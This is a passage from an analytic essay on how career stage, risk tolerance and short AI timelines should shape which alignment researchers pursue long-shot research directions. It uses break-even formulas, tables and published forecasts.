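Now suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone who used the successful method has the same chance of getting it. If all thirty use the better method, each has a 2 percent chance. The first to switch would have a chance of about 12 percent, so people start to leave. They stop when nobody can gain by switching, at approximately

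n* = p₁N / (p₁ + p₂).

Here that means 20 chemists work on the better method and 10 on the other, and each chemist has a 3 percent chance of the prize. The community's chance of success is 89.8 percent, almost as high as with the best split. Chemists who want only the prize therefore do much better for science than chemists who all choose the method most likely to work.

Competition can fail to produce this result if a method makes little progress until several people work on it. Suppose, in another version of the model, that each method needs eight people to reach its full potential. A chemist who leaves the crowded method by herself has a 1.3 percent chance of the prize, down from 2 percent, so everyone stays. If four leave together, each has a 3.75 percent chance. Kitcher suggests that lab directors can solve the problem by moving their whole group.

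The lab director is the model's closest equivalent to a senior scientist, and she is useful because other people follow her. The chemists are otherwise identical, and the number of years left in their careers doesn't affect the result. But Kitcher also thinks perseverance and personal investment can help keep scientists spread across approaches. Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown it was impossible. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having a few people like du Toit. This suggests that senior researchers whose skills tie them to an older approach can be useful, since they may keep it alive while newcomers crowd into a new one.

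*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) explains why the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Strevens argues that this rule divides resources among research programs in a way that benefits society as much as possible. Career stage does not matter under the rule, because being first earns the same credit with one year left in a career as with thirty.

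*Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that Kitcher and Strevens's defense of the rule depends on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated. If first reports are often wrong, a second team that checks them does valuable work but gets little credit. The rule also gives researchers little reason to publish a dead end, although doing so could save others years.

Neither account determines who should take the less popular approach, so the choice depends on comparative advantage. *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026) reports that younger and older scientists suffer the same penalty when they move to a new field. If that penalty is proportional, neither group has a comparative advantage in changing fields. The best choice can also depend on a researcher's colleagues. *Sails and Anchors* (Pelletier and Wirtz, 2023) finds that in biomedical publications, people with wide-ranging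 research backgrounds help teams combine distant ideas only when the team also has a substantial share of specialists. A field may therefore do better with mixed teams than with a rule that assigns all exploration to one career stage.

### Accepting more risk than a career rewards

Some researchers care more about how much good their work does than about what it brings them. 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup?* argues that such people should accept more risk, using data on venture-backed startups. The founders' shares were eventually worth $9.2 million per company on average, but less than $1 million in two-thirds of companies. For a founder with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, the gamble is worth only about $0.9 million, because the first million dollars improves her life much more than the tenth. If she plans to donate the money, the tenth million can help about as many people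 as the first, unless she gives so much that the cause runs out of good uses for it.

A research finding, like a donation, is just as useful to other people when its author has already made others. A researcher who counts only this benefit should therefore take the long shot worth 8 if its chance of success is above 12.5 percent. If she previously valued the logarithm of her remaining output, switching to this threshold lowers her bar more the fewer years she has left, so the argument should change senior researchers' choices more than junior researchers'. Long shots below the threshold are still a bad choice unless they also teach the field something.

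Losing a researcher's job also matters less to the field's progress than to her career if someone else would take her place. A newcomer with 35 years left and a 30 percent chance that failure would end her career had a break-even belief of 7.4 percent. If her replacement would be 80 percent as productive, the field loses only a fifth of her future work when she leaves, and the break-even belief falls to 2.1 percent. A long shot that would be a mistake for her own career could therefore still be worth taking for the field's progress.

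However, the researcher still has to support herself. A commenter on *Does it make sense for EA's to be more risk-seeking in earning*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that the case for risk understates the personal downsides. Someone who earns $100,000 and donates $10,000 would have to accept harder work and a 90 percent chance of losing income. She spends most of her income on herself and her family, so she has good reason to dislike that gamble even if her donations do as much good as she hopes.

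She also needs standing to continue her work, because employers and collaborators have to trust her. Musser describes the evolutionary biologist Brandon Ogbunu, whose conventional success lets him change topics and write a magazine column that brings no professional credit. But poor job prospects can also make newcomers bolder. One graduate student told the biologist Carl Bergstrom that the odds of an academic career were so poor that it made sense to gamble aggressively.

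80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* tries to reconcile the two positions by advising people to make sure they can withstand failure, rule out options that could do serious harm, and then aim as high as they can. A newcomer might save a year's expenses before starting a long shot, or finish a safe paper first. *Be more ambitious* adds that other people's caution leaves less competition for the riskiest options. This argument is stronger for a neglected alignment theory than for a fashionable one, where others might reach the same result only slightly later without her.

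### Testing whether failures spread

To learn how much an explorer's career stage matters to alignment, funders could track whether researchers report their failed projects and whether anyone later tries the same directions. They would need grant applications and project records as well as papers, because a second failure may also go unpublished.

Comparing reported failures with unreported ones could mislead, since researchers may be more likely to write up a failure when they know others are interested in that research direction. A funder could instead choose half of its failed projects at random and pay the researchers to write reports on them. Experts who didn't know which projects had reports would then count later attempts at each project's direction.

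Suppose a dead end attracts five later two-year attempts on average if it goes unreported, but only one if a report is published. Each report would then save about eight years of work. In the earlier example, the explorer with 35 years left gained only 2.5 more from her new skills than the one with 10 years left, so the funder could mostly ignore how close each researcher was to retirement when deciding who should explore. If reports didn't prevent repeat attempts, the case for early-career explorers would be much stronger.

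The funder could also compare people who had only read a report with people who had worked with the explorer. If only her former colleagues avoided the dead end, a senior researcher's long shot would be worth much more to the field when newcomers worked with her.

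## What short AI timelines change

In most of the comparisons so far, a researcher can use what she discovers until she retires. In alignment, the deadline could leave her much less time. A newcomer with 35 working years left might then have no more usable time than a colleague close to retirement.

### A deadline in the break-even formula

The formula for the break-even belief treats retirement as an event with a constant chance of arriving each year. If human research has no value after the deadline, the deadline works just like retirement, since a researcher stops gaining from a good direction when the first of the two arrives. Its hazard rate h therefore simply adds to r:

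p* = (r + h)s / ((r + h)g + λ(g − s)).

The table uses the earlier baseline numbers, with s = 1, g = 5, λ = 0.2, and r = 0.05 for the early-career researcher and 0.15 for the senior one.

| Hazard rate of the deadline | Even chance that it arrives within | Early-career threshold | Senior threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No deadline | 4.8% | 9.7% |
| 0.03 | 23 years | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| 0.12 | 5.8 years | 10.3% | 12.6% |
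| 0.45 | 1.5 years | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| 0.69 | 1 year | 16.4% | 16.8% |

Both researchers should explore less as the deadline gets closer, but the early-career researcher's threshold rises much more. The gap between the two thresholds falls from 4.9 percentage points with no deadline to 0.6 points at a hazard rate of 0.45, so the advantage of a long career nearly disappears. Both thresholds approach 20 percent, the threshold for someone who ignores the future, because neither researcher has time to use what she learns.

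Both researchers should also give up sooner on a direction that has produced no success. For a direction with a 20 percent chance of being good, a hazard rate of 0.12 cuts the time they should persist from 8.0 to 3.9 years for the early-career researcher and from 4.2 to 2.8 years for the senior one. At a hazard rate of 0.45, the times fall to 1.7 and 1.4 years, both about the length of a fellowship.

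A short deadline doesn't remove the other differences between career stages. Without a deadline, the senior researcher whose safe work was worth 3 and whose good risky direction was worth 10 had a break-even belief of 15.5 percent. At a hazard rate of 0.45, hers is 24.3 percent and the newcomer's is 15.2 percent, so the opportunity-cost argument still favors giving the senior researcher the safe work. Job security matters less with a short deadline, because a newcomer who loses her post loses fewer useful years. In the simple bandit example, a 25 percent chance that failure ends her career multiplies her threshold by eight if she has thirty years left, but raises it by less than half if she has three.

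In these figures, a researcher's achievements count fully before the deadline and not at all after it. If AI systems take over only part of alignment research, human work after the deadline keeps some of its value, and the thresholds lie between those calculated with and without a deadline.

### How soon the deadline might come

Forecasters usually report a median date, by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. If the hazard rate is constant, one can calculate it from the median:

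h = ln 2 / (years until the median date),

where ln 2 is about 0.69. A median six years away gives a hazard rate of about 0.12.

The best-known forecasts concern different events. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether anyone can grade such predictions, compares several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals at 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median answer was 2050, which gives a hazard rate of about 0.03. This median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032, which gives a hazard rate of about 0.12.

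Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower event. He expects an "automated coder" before AI that can do everything. An AI company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Measured from the end of 2026, the new median gives a hazard rate of about 0.45.

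In November 2026, he and his colleagues moved their forecasts still earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. If the median is about a year away, the hazard rate is 0.69 and the thresholds are 16.4 and 16.8 percent. An early-career researcher's longer career then gives her almost no reason to take more risks than a senior researcher.

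Their main new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8), and saw no significant bottlenecks to further progress. But METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the forecast's most important input.

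Other writers are less sure about 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50 percent. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, he finds that the length of the real research tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected. He uses little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they describe.

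Forecasts of long timelines deserve some suspicion too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. That is a reason not to rely on a median of 2050, although people who underestimate progress over 18 months could still be right about the last steps to AGI.

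The choice of which event to forecast can matter more than the choice of forecaster. In a survey described in Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance to a similar-sounding event, the automation of every occupation, by 2098. Counting from 2026, the first date gives an early-career threshold of 7.4 percent and the second gives 5.4 percent.

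The deadline is separate from these events. Automated coders could arrive years before AI can do good alignment research, especially research that nobody can score automatically, which AI agents have so far done badly. The deadline would then come later than the forecast. It would come earlier if people lost the ability to change the outcome while AI still needed their help with research. This point of no return matches the deadline more closely than the events with published medians do. Mowshowitz treats it separately from the arrival of any particular AI system and thinks it could come in 2027 but probably won't.

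A deliberate slowdown would also move the deadline. Lifland and colleagues assume there won't be a substantial one, though they argue for a pause. If governments or companies slowed AI enough to move the median from one and a half years away to six years away, the early-career threshold would fall from 15.2 percent to about 10 percent, and a longer career would again have some value.

### An uncertain date

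A researcher who doesn't know which forecast to believe can do better by averaging her usable years across the forecasts than by putting an average date into the formula. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to come in 3 years or in 20. A newcomer with 35 working years left will have 3 or 20 usable years, or 11.5 on average. A senior researcher with 10 years left will have 3 or 10, or 6.5 on average. If the deadline were certain to come in 11.5 years, they would have 11.5 and 10. The newcomer's advantage is therefore 5 years when the date is uncertain, compared with 1.5 when it is known, because only she can use the years after the senior researcher retires.

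In the simple bandit example, the break-even belief depends only on the average number of usable years. The table shows how the break-even belief changes with the chance that the deadline comes in 3 years rather than 20.

| Chance that the deadline is in 3 years | Usable years with a 35-year career left | Usable years with a 10-year career left | Break-even beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 10 | 1.2% and 2.4% |
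| 50% | 11.5 | 6.5 | 2.1% and 3.7% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 4.4 | 3.8% and 5.4% |
| 95% | 3.9 | 3.4 | 6.1% and 6.9% |
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 7.7% and 7.7% |

Career length stops mattering only when a researcher is very confident that the deadline is short. Even at 80 percent confidence, the newcomer's threshold is about 30 percent lower than the senior researcher's.

Real forecasts have this spread. In an August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead gave a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. A constant hazard rate that fits his first figure would imply about 90 percent by 2035, so he gives a later date twice the probability that a constant rate would. His hazard rate is about 0.27 a year up to 2030 and, if the automated coder hasn't arrived by then, about 0.14 a year over the next five years. He has since joined the forecast for 2027,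 but the point about the shape of the distribution still holds. If AI turns out to be harder than expected, it will probably take much longer.

Averaging hazard rates hides this possibility. Suppose an early-career researcher gives equal weight to a hazard rate of 0.03, from the expert panel, and one of 0.45, from Kokotajlo's earlier median. After discounting and allowing for retirement, she expects 12.5 useful years in the first case and 2 in the second, an average of 7.3. If she instead averaged the two rates to get 0.24, she would expect only 3.4 years and give up much too easily on directions that need time.

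### Training first and results that come late

A newcomer may have to train before she can try a long shot. If training takes m years, the chance that she finishes it before the deadline is e^(−hm).

| Hazard rate of the deadline | Still time after two years of training | Still time after a five-year PhD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 94% | 86% |
| 0.12 | 79% | 55% |
| 0.45 | 41% | 11% |
| 0.69 | 25% | 3% |

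Training can still be worthwhile, because she would get less done without it. Suppose she could start now at half the output she would have after training, and that she would never improve without training. With r at 0.05, two years of training are worthwhile if the median date of the deadline is more than about 2.3 years away. A five-year PhD that doubles her output is worthwhile only if the median is more than 7.8 years away. If the PhD triples her output, the median needs to be only about four years away. On the Metaculus median, whether she should do a PhD would therefore depend on how much she expected to learn from it, while on Lifland and colleagues' forecast she should start work at once.

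Senior researchers avoid this wait only if they stay close to what they know. One who moves to a distant topic may need two years to become productive there, and if the deadline is near, those years take up the same share of her remaining time as they would of a newcomer's.

Long shots can also take time to matter after they succeed. A new theory of how AI systems acquire goals might need two more years of testing before any company used it to change how it trains a system, while a safe project on a known technique could be useful within months. If a success matters only when it comes at least d years before the deadline, its expected value falls from g to g × e^(−hd), where h is the hazard rate. With a two-year delay and a hazard rate of 0.12, the thresholds rise from 10.3 to 13.5 percent and from 12.6 to 16.4 percent. At a hazard rate of 0.45, they rise from about 15 percent to 41 percent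 for the early-career researcher and 42 percent for the senior one. At that rate, if the delay is longer than about 3.6 years, neither should take the long shot, even if she is certain that the direction is good.

A short deadline therefore affects which long shots are worth trying much more than who should try them. It has the least effect on long shots that can be tested quickly. If a good direction averages one success a year instead of one every five years, and results are useful immediately, the thresholds at a hazard rate of 0.45 are only 7.7 and 8.6 percent. Newcomers can try such long shots without much training if a mentor supplies the idea, and the work fits in a short fellowship.

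### If safe work can't make AI safe enough

All the calculations above assume that the results of low-risk research add up, so that two modest papers are worth twice as much as one, but this may not hold in alignment. Suppose that we could measure the safety of advanced AI on a scale from 0 to 100, that anything below 90 ends in disaster, and that known techniques have reached 50. If all the low-risk work that researchers can finish before the deadline would raise this to 60, the outcome is still disaster. A long shot that could raise it to 95 is worth trying, however unlikely it is to succeed.

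In the formula, this means that s is zero, so the break-even belief is zero for everybody. Both newcomers and senior researchers should then abandon safe work. Career stage still matters to a funder with only one salary to offer, who would give it to the person most likely to succeed before the deadline. If p is the chance that her direction is good and q is her yearly chance of retiring, her chance of a success in time is

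pλ / (λ + h + q).

Without a deadline, having many years left in a career is a large advantage here too. With λ at 0.2 and retirement hazards of 0.03 for a newcomer and 0.13 for a senior researcher, the senior researcher's directions must be 43 percent more likely to be good for her to have the same chance of a success. At a deadline hazard of 0.45, they need to be only 15 percent more likely, so a small advantage in judgment is enough to make her the better choice.

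The next table uses the earlier example in which a newcomer's favorite directions have an 18 percent chance of being good and a senior researcher's have a 47 percent chance.

| Hazard rate of the deadline | Newcomer who can start now | Newcomer who trains for two years | Senior researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| 0.12 | 10.3% | 7.6% | 20.9% |
| 0.45 | 5.3% | 2.0% | 12.1% |

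Without a deadline, the senior researcher is about twice as likely to succeed as the newcomer who needs training, but at a hazard rate of 0.45 she is six times as likely. This is the strongest case in the models for giving senior researchers the long shots, and it reverses the usual advice that they should stay with safe work because their time is valuable. If safe work can't change the outcome, nothing is lost by giving it up. But this case depends on senior researchers having much better judgment, and the evidence for that is weak.

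The premise is also hard to establish. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and Mowshowitz has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if somebody builds it in 2027. But Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) raises the possibility that current AI is unusually safe, because developers first train it on human writing, which gives it a deep understanding of human values. Advanced AI is more likely to come from the same methods if timelines are short, and low-risk research on those methods could then be enough.

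Nobody knows how much safety is enough, so safe work has some value. If the required level is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100, raising safety from 50 to 60 removes a fifth of the danger. A researcher who thinks safe work has a one-in-four chance of being able to affect the outcome should set s to 0.25. At a hazard rate of 0.45, her break-even belief is then 3.6 percent if she is early in her career and 3.8 percent if she is senior, compared with about 15 percent for someone sure that safe work matters. When the deadline is close, researchers' choices should therefore depend far more on how much they value safe work than on their career stage.

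Low-risk research can also contribute indirectly, by helping riskier projects succeed. A test that shows a dangerous flaw in a released system might persuade a government to slow development, which would give those projects more time. A new theory may be useless until someone does the routine work of applying it to large systems.

### Planning for the timeline where one can do most

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, noticed newcomers dropping their other plans to work on projects that would matter only if AGI came soon, often before they had the skills to contribute. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* suggests that a newcomer instead write down how likely she thinks AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, what she would do if she were certain of each date, and how much each plan would lower the chance of disaster. She would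 then multiply each plan's benefit by the probability of its date and work towards the plan with the highest product, which is the "argmax" in the title.

As an example, take a newcomer who gives the three dates probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent, with made-up values for three plans.

| Plan | Value if 2027 | Value if 2032 | Value if 2042 | Kidd's product | Average over all three dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
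| Start safe projects now | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Train for two years, then try a long shot | 0 | 5 | 7 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Do a PhD, then try a long shot | 0 | 1 | 12 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Kidd's product is highest for the PhD because the junior researcher could contribute most in 2042, even though she thinks that date is the least likely. But the two-year plan is better on average, since it would also be valuable if AGI came at another date. Kidd partly allows for this by adding the "~", which stands for blending the plans, and he suggests that risk-averse people choose a plan that would be useful in all three cases. A senior researcher would usually get a different answer from the same procedure. Her best plan is probably the one for the earliest date, because she could contribute fully in 2027 and a PhD would add little.

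Commenters on the post argue that newcomers are likely to write down values that are too low for the early years. One thinks people overestimate how long they need to train, since a few researchers have made useful contributions in their first year and several respected senior ones have only a few years of experience. Another describes people who justify a PhD by saying they could do nothing if AGI came soon, but who haven't considered work outside research, such as governance. If the commenters are right, the zeros in the table's first column are too low. Raising the two-year plan's first value to 1 wouldn't change the ranking, but a newcomer who could already do work worth 6 in 2027 would do better to start at once.

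The number of other researchers matters too. One commenter says that being one of 300 people in a field seems more useful than being one of 1,500. Another worries that if most newcomers followed the advice and started PhDs, the field would produce less research in the meantime, so each should consider what the others are doing. This resembles the problem of Kitcher's chemists, who did badly when they all picked the method that looked best to each of them.

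The objection most relevant to exploration is that following a plan also produces information. A person who plans as if one date were certain sees no point in learning whether the date is right, or whether she would be good at research if it came later. A newcomer can test her ability by trying research for a few months before committing to a PhD, as another commenter recommends. Senior researchers have less to learn about themselves, so this reason for exploring applies mainly to people early in their careers.

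One commenter uses the 1/e rule to estimate how long to explore. The rule comes from a puzzle in which a person sees candidates one at a time, can't go back to any of them, and wants to pick the very best. She should let about 37 percent go by and then take the first who is better than all the earlier ones. With 15 years until AGI, this suggests exploring for five or six years. But the commenter notes that the answer depends on when exploration began. Counting earlier work as a software engineer leaves about three more years, and counting a computer science degree as well leaves less than one. By this reasoning, a senior researcher should probably have stopped exploring already. The rule is a poor guide in both cases, because a researcher can return to an earlier direction and can benefit from one that isn't the best.

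### Whether short timelines deserve priority

Kidd leaves each person to estimate how much their work can achieve if AGI comes early or late. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines this question by comparing three dates by which AI could fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It finds considerations on both sides. Work may achieve more if the earliest date is right, because few people are preparing for it and the risk that AI systems seize control is higher. But later dates give researchers more time to recruit and train others and to understand the problem. Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is good, and that future could be worse after a rushed transition, which could leave a handful of people with nearly all the power.

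Two of Forethought's researchers put rough numbers on the last point. They estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, bad values and failures of moral reflection, and multiplied them. A future without an AI takeover was worth 29 percent more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one by one estimate, and 54 percent more by the other. Lowering the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 one. Forethought puts little weight on the exact figures and admits that the same people could have reached the opposite ranking on a different day.

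Forethought thinks it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet this condition and should concentrate on short timelines. Funders should focus more on AGI arriving around 2035, because there is too little time before 2027 to train many people or build organizations that could use the money well. Efforts to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, probably achieve the most if AGI arrives even later.

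The same arithmetic applies to newcomers, who fall between these groups. Suppose a newcomer could lower the risk by half a unit before 2027, and by a whole unit by 2035 after proper training. Using the two estimates, she should plan for 2035 unless she thinks 2027 is at least 2.6 to 3.1 times as likely as 2035. A senior researcher who could achieve two units before 2027 and one by 2035 should plan for 2027 even if it is somewhat less likely. Forethought published its note in January 2026. Anyone who now accepts Lifland and colleagues' forecast may think 2027 is several times as likely as 2035, and then even the newcomer should plan for 2027.

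Growth in the field works in the same direction for both. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, from which many alignment researchers come, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. If the number of alignment researchers grew at that rate, there would be about two to six times as many after eight years. A newcomer who contributes then would be one of many more researchers, and she has to improve enough in the meantime to make up for that.

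A simpler argument for acting on short timelines first is that work for a close deadline must happen now, while most work that helps only if the deadline is far away can wait until that becomes clear. Researchers can change their plans if an early deadline doesn't come, but they can't go back and prepare for one they ignored. They also know more about the AI systems of the next two years than about those of 2040, so they can more easily choose useful projects for short timelines.

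In the bandit example, suppose again that the deadline is equally likely to come in 3 or 20 years. A researcher can try a risky direction now, or do safe work for three years and try it only if the deadline hasn't arrived. If the direction is good, she loses three years of benefits by waiting. If it is bad and the deadline is close, waiting saves her from wasting one of her last three years. Trying now is better if the direction has more than a 4 percent chance of being good, and this threshold is the same for a newcomer with 35 years left in her career as for a senior researcher with 10. Career length matters only after the three years have passed. The newcomer then has 17 usable years and should try anything above 1.4 percent, while the senior researcher has 7 and should require 3.4 percent. An uncertain deadline can thus give newcomers a good reason to take risks that seniors shouldn't,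 but only once the early deadline has passed.

Some work can't wait in this way, and training is the clearest example for a newcomer. Suppose she can do urgent work now at half the output she would have after two years of training. If she works for three years and then trains, she produces 1.5 units before an early deadline and 16.5 before a late one. If she trains first, she produces 1 and 18. Training first is better unless the early deadline is more than 75 percent likely. Recruiting students and pursuing long shots that need many years can't wait either, because nobody can make up for a late start by hurrying at the end. A senior researcher already has her skills, so she loses much less by doing the urgent work first.

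Mowshowitz warns against relying on either date. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 might allow, or if it has no fallback when the crucial events come later. Few plans can fully avoid both problems, but a newcomer can come close by learning on projects that are useful in themselves. A senior researcher can come close by having newcomers work with her on a long shot they could continue after she retires.
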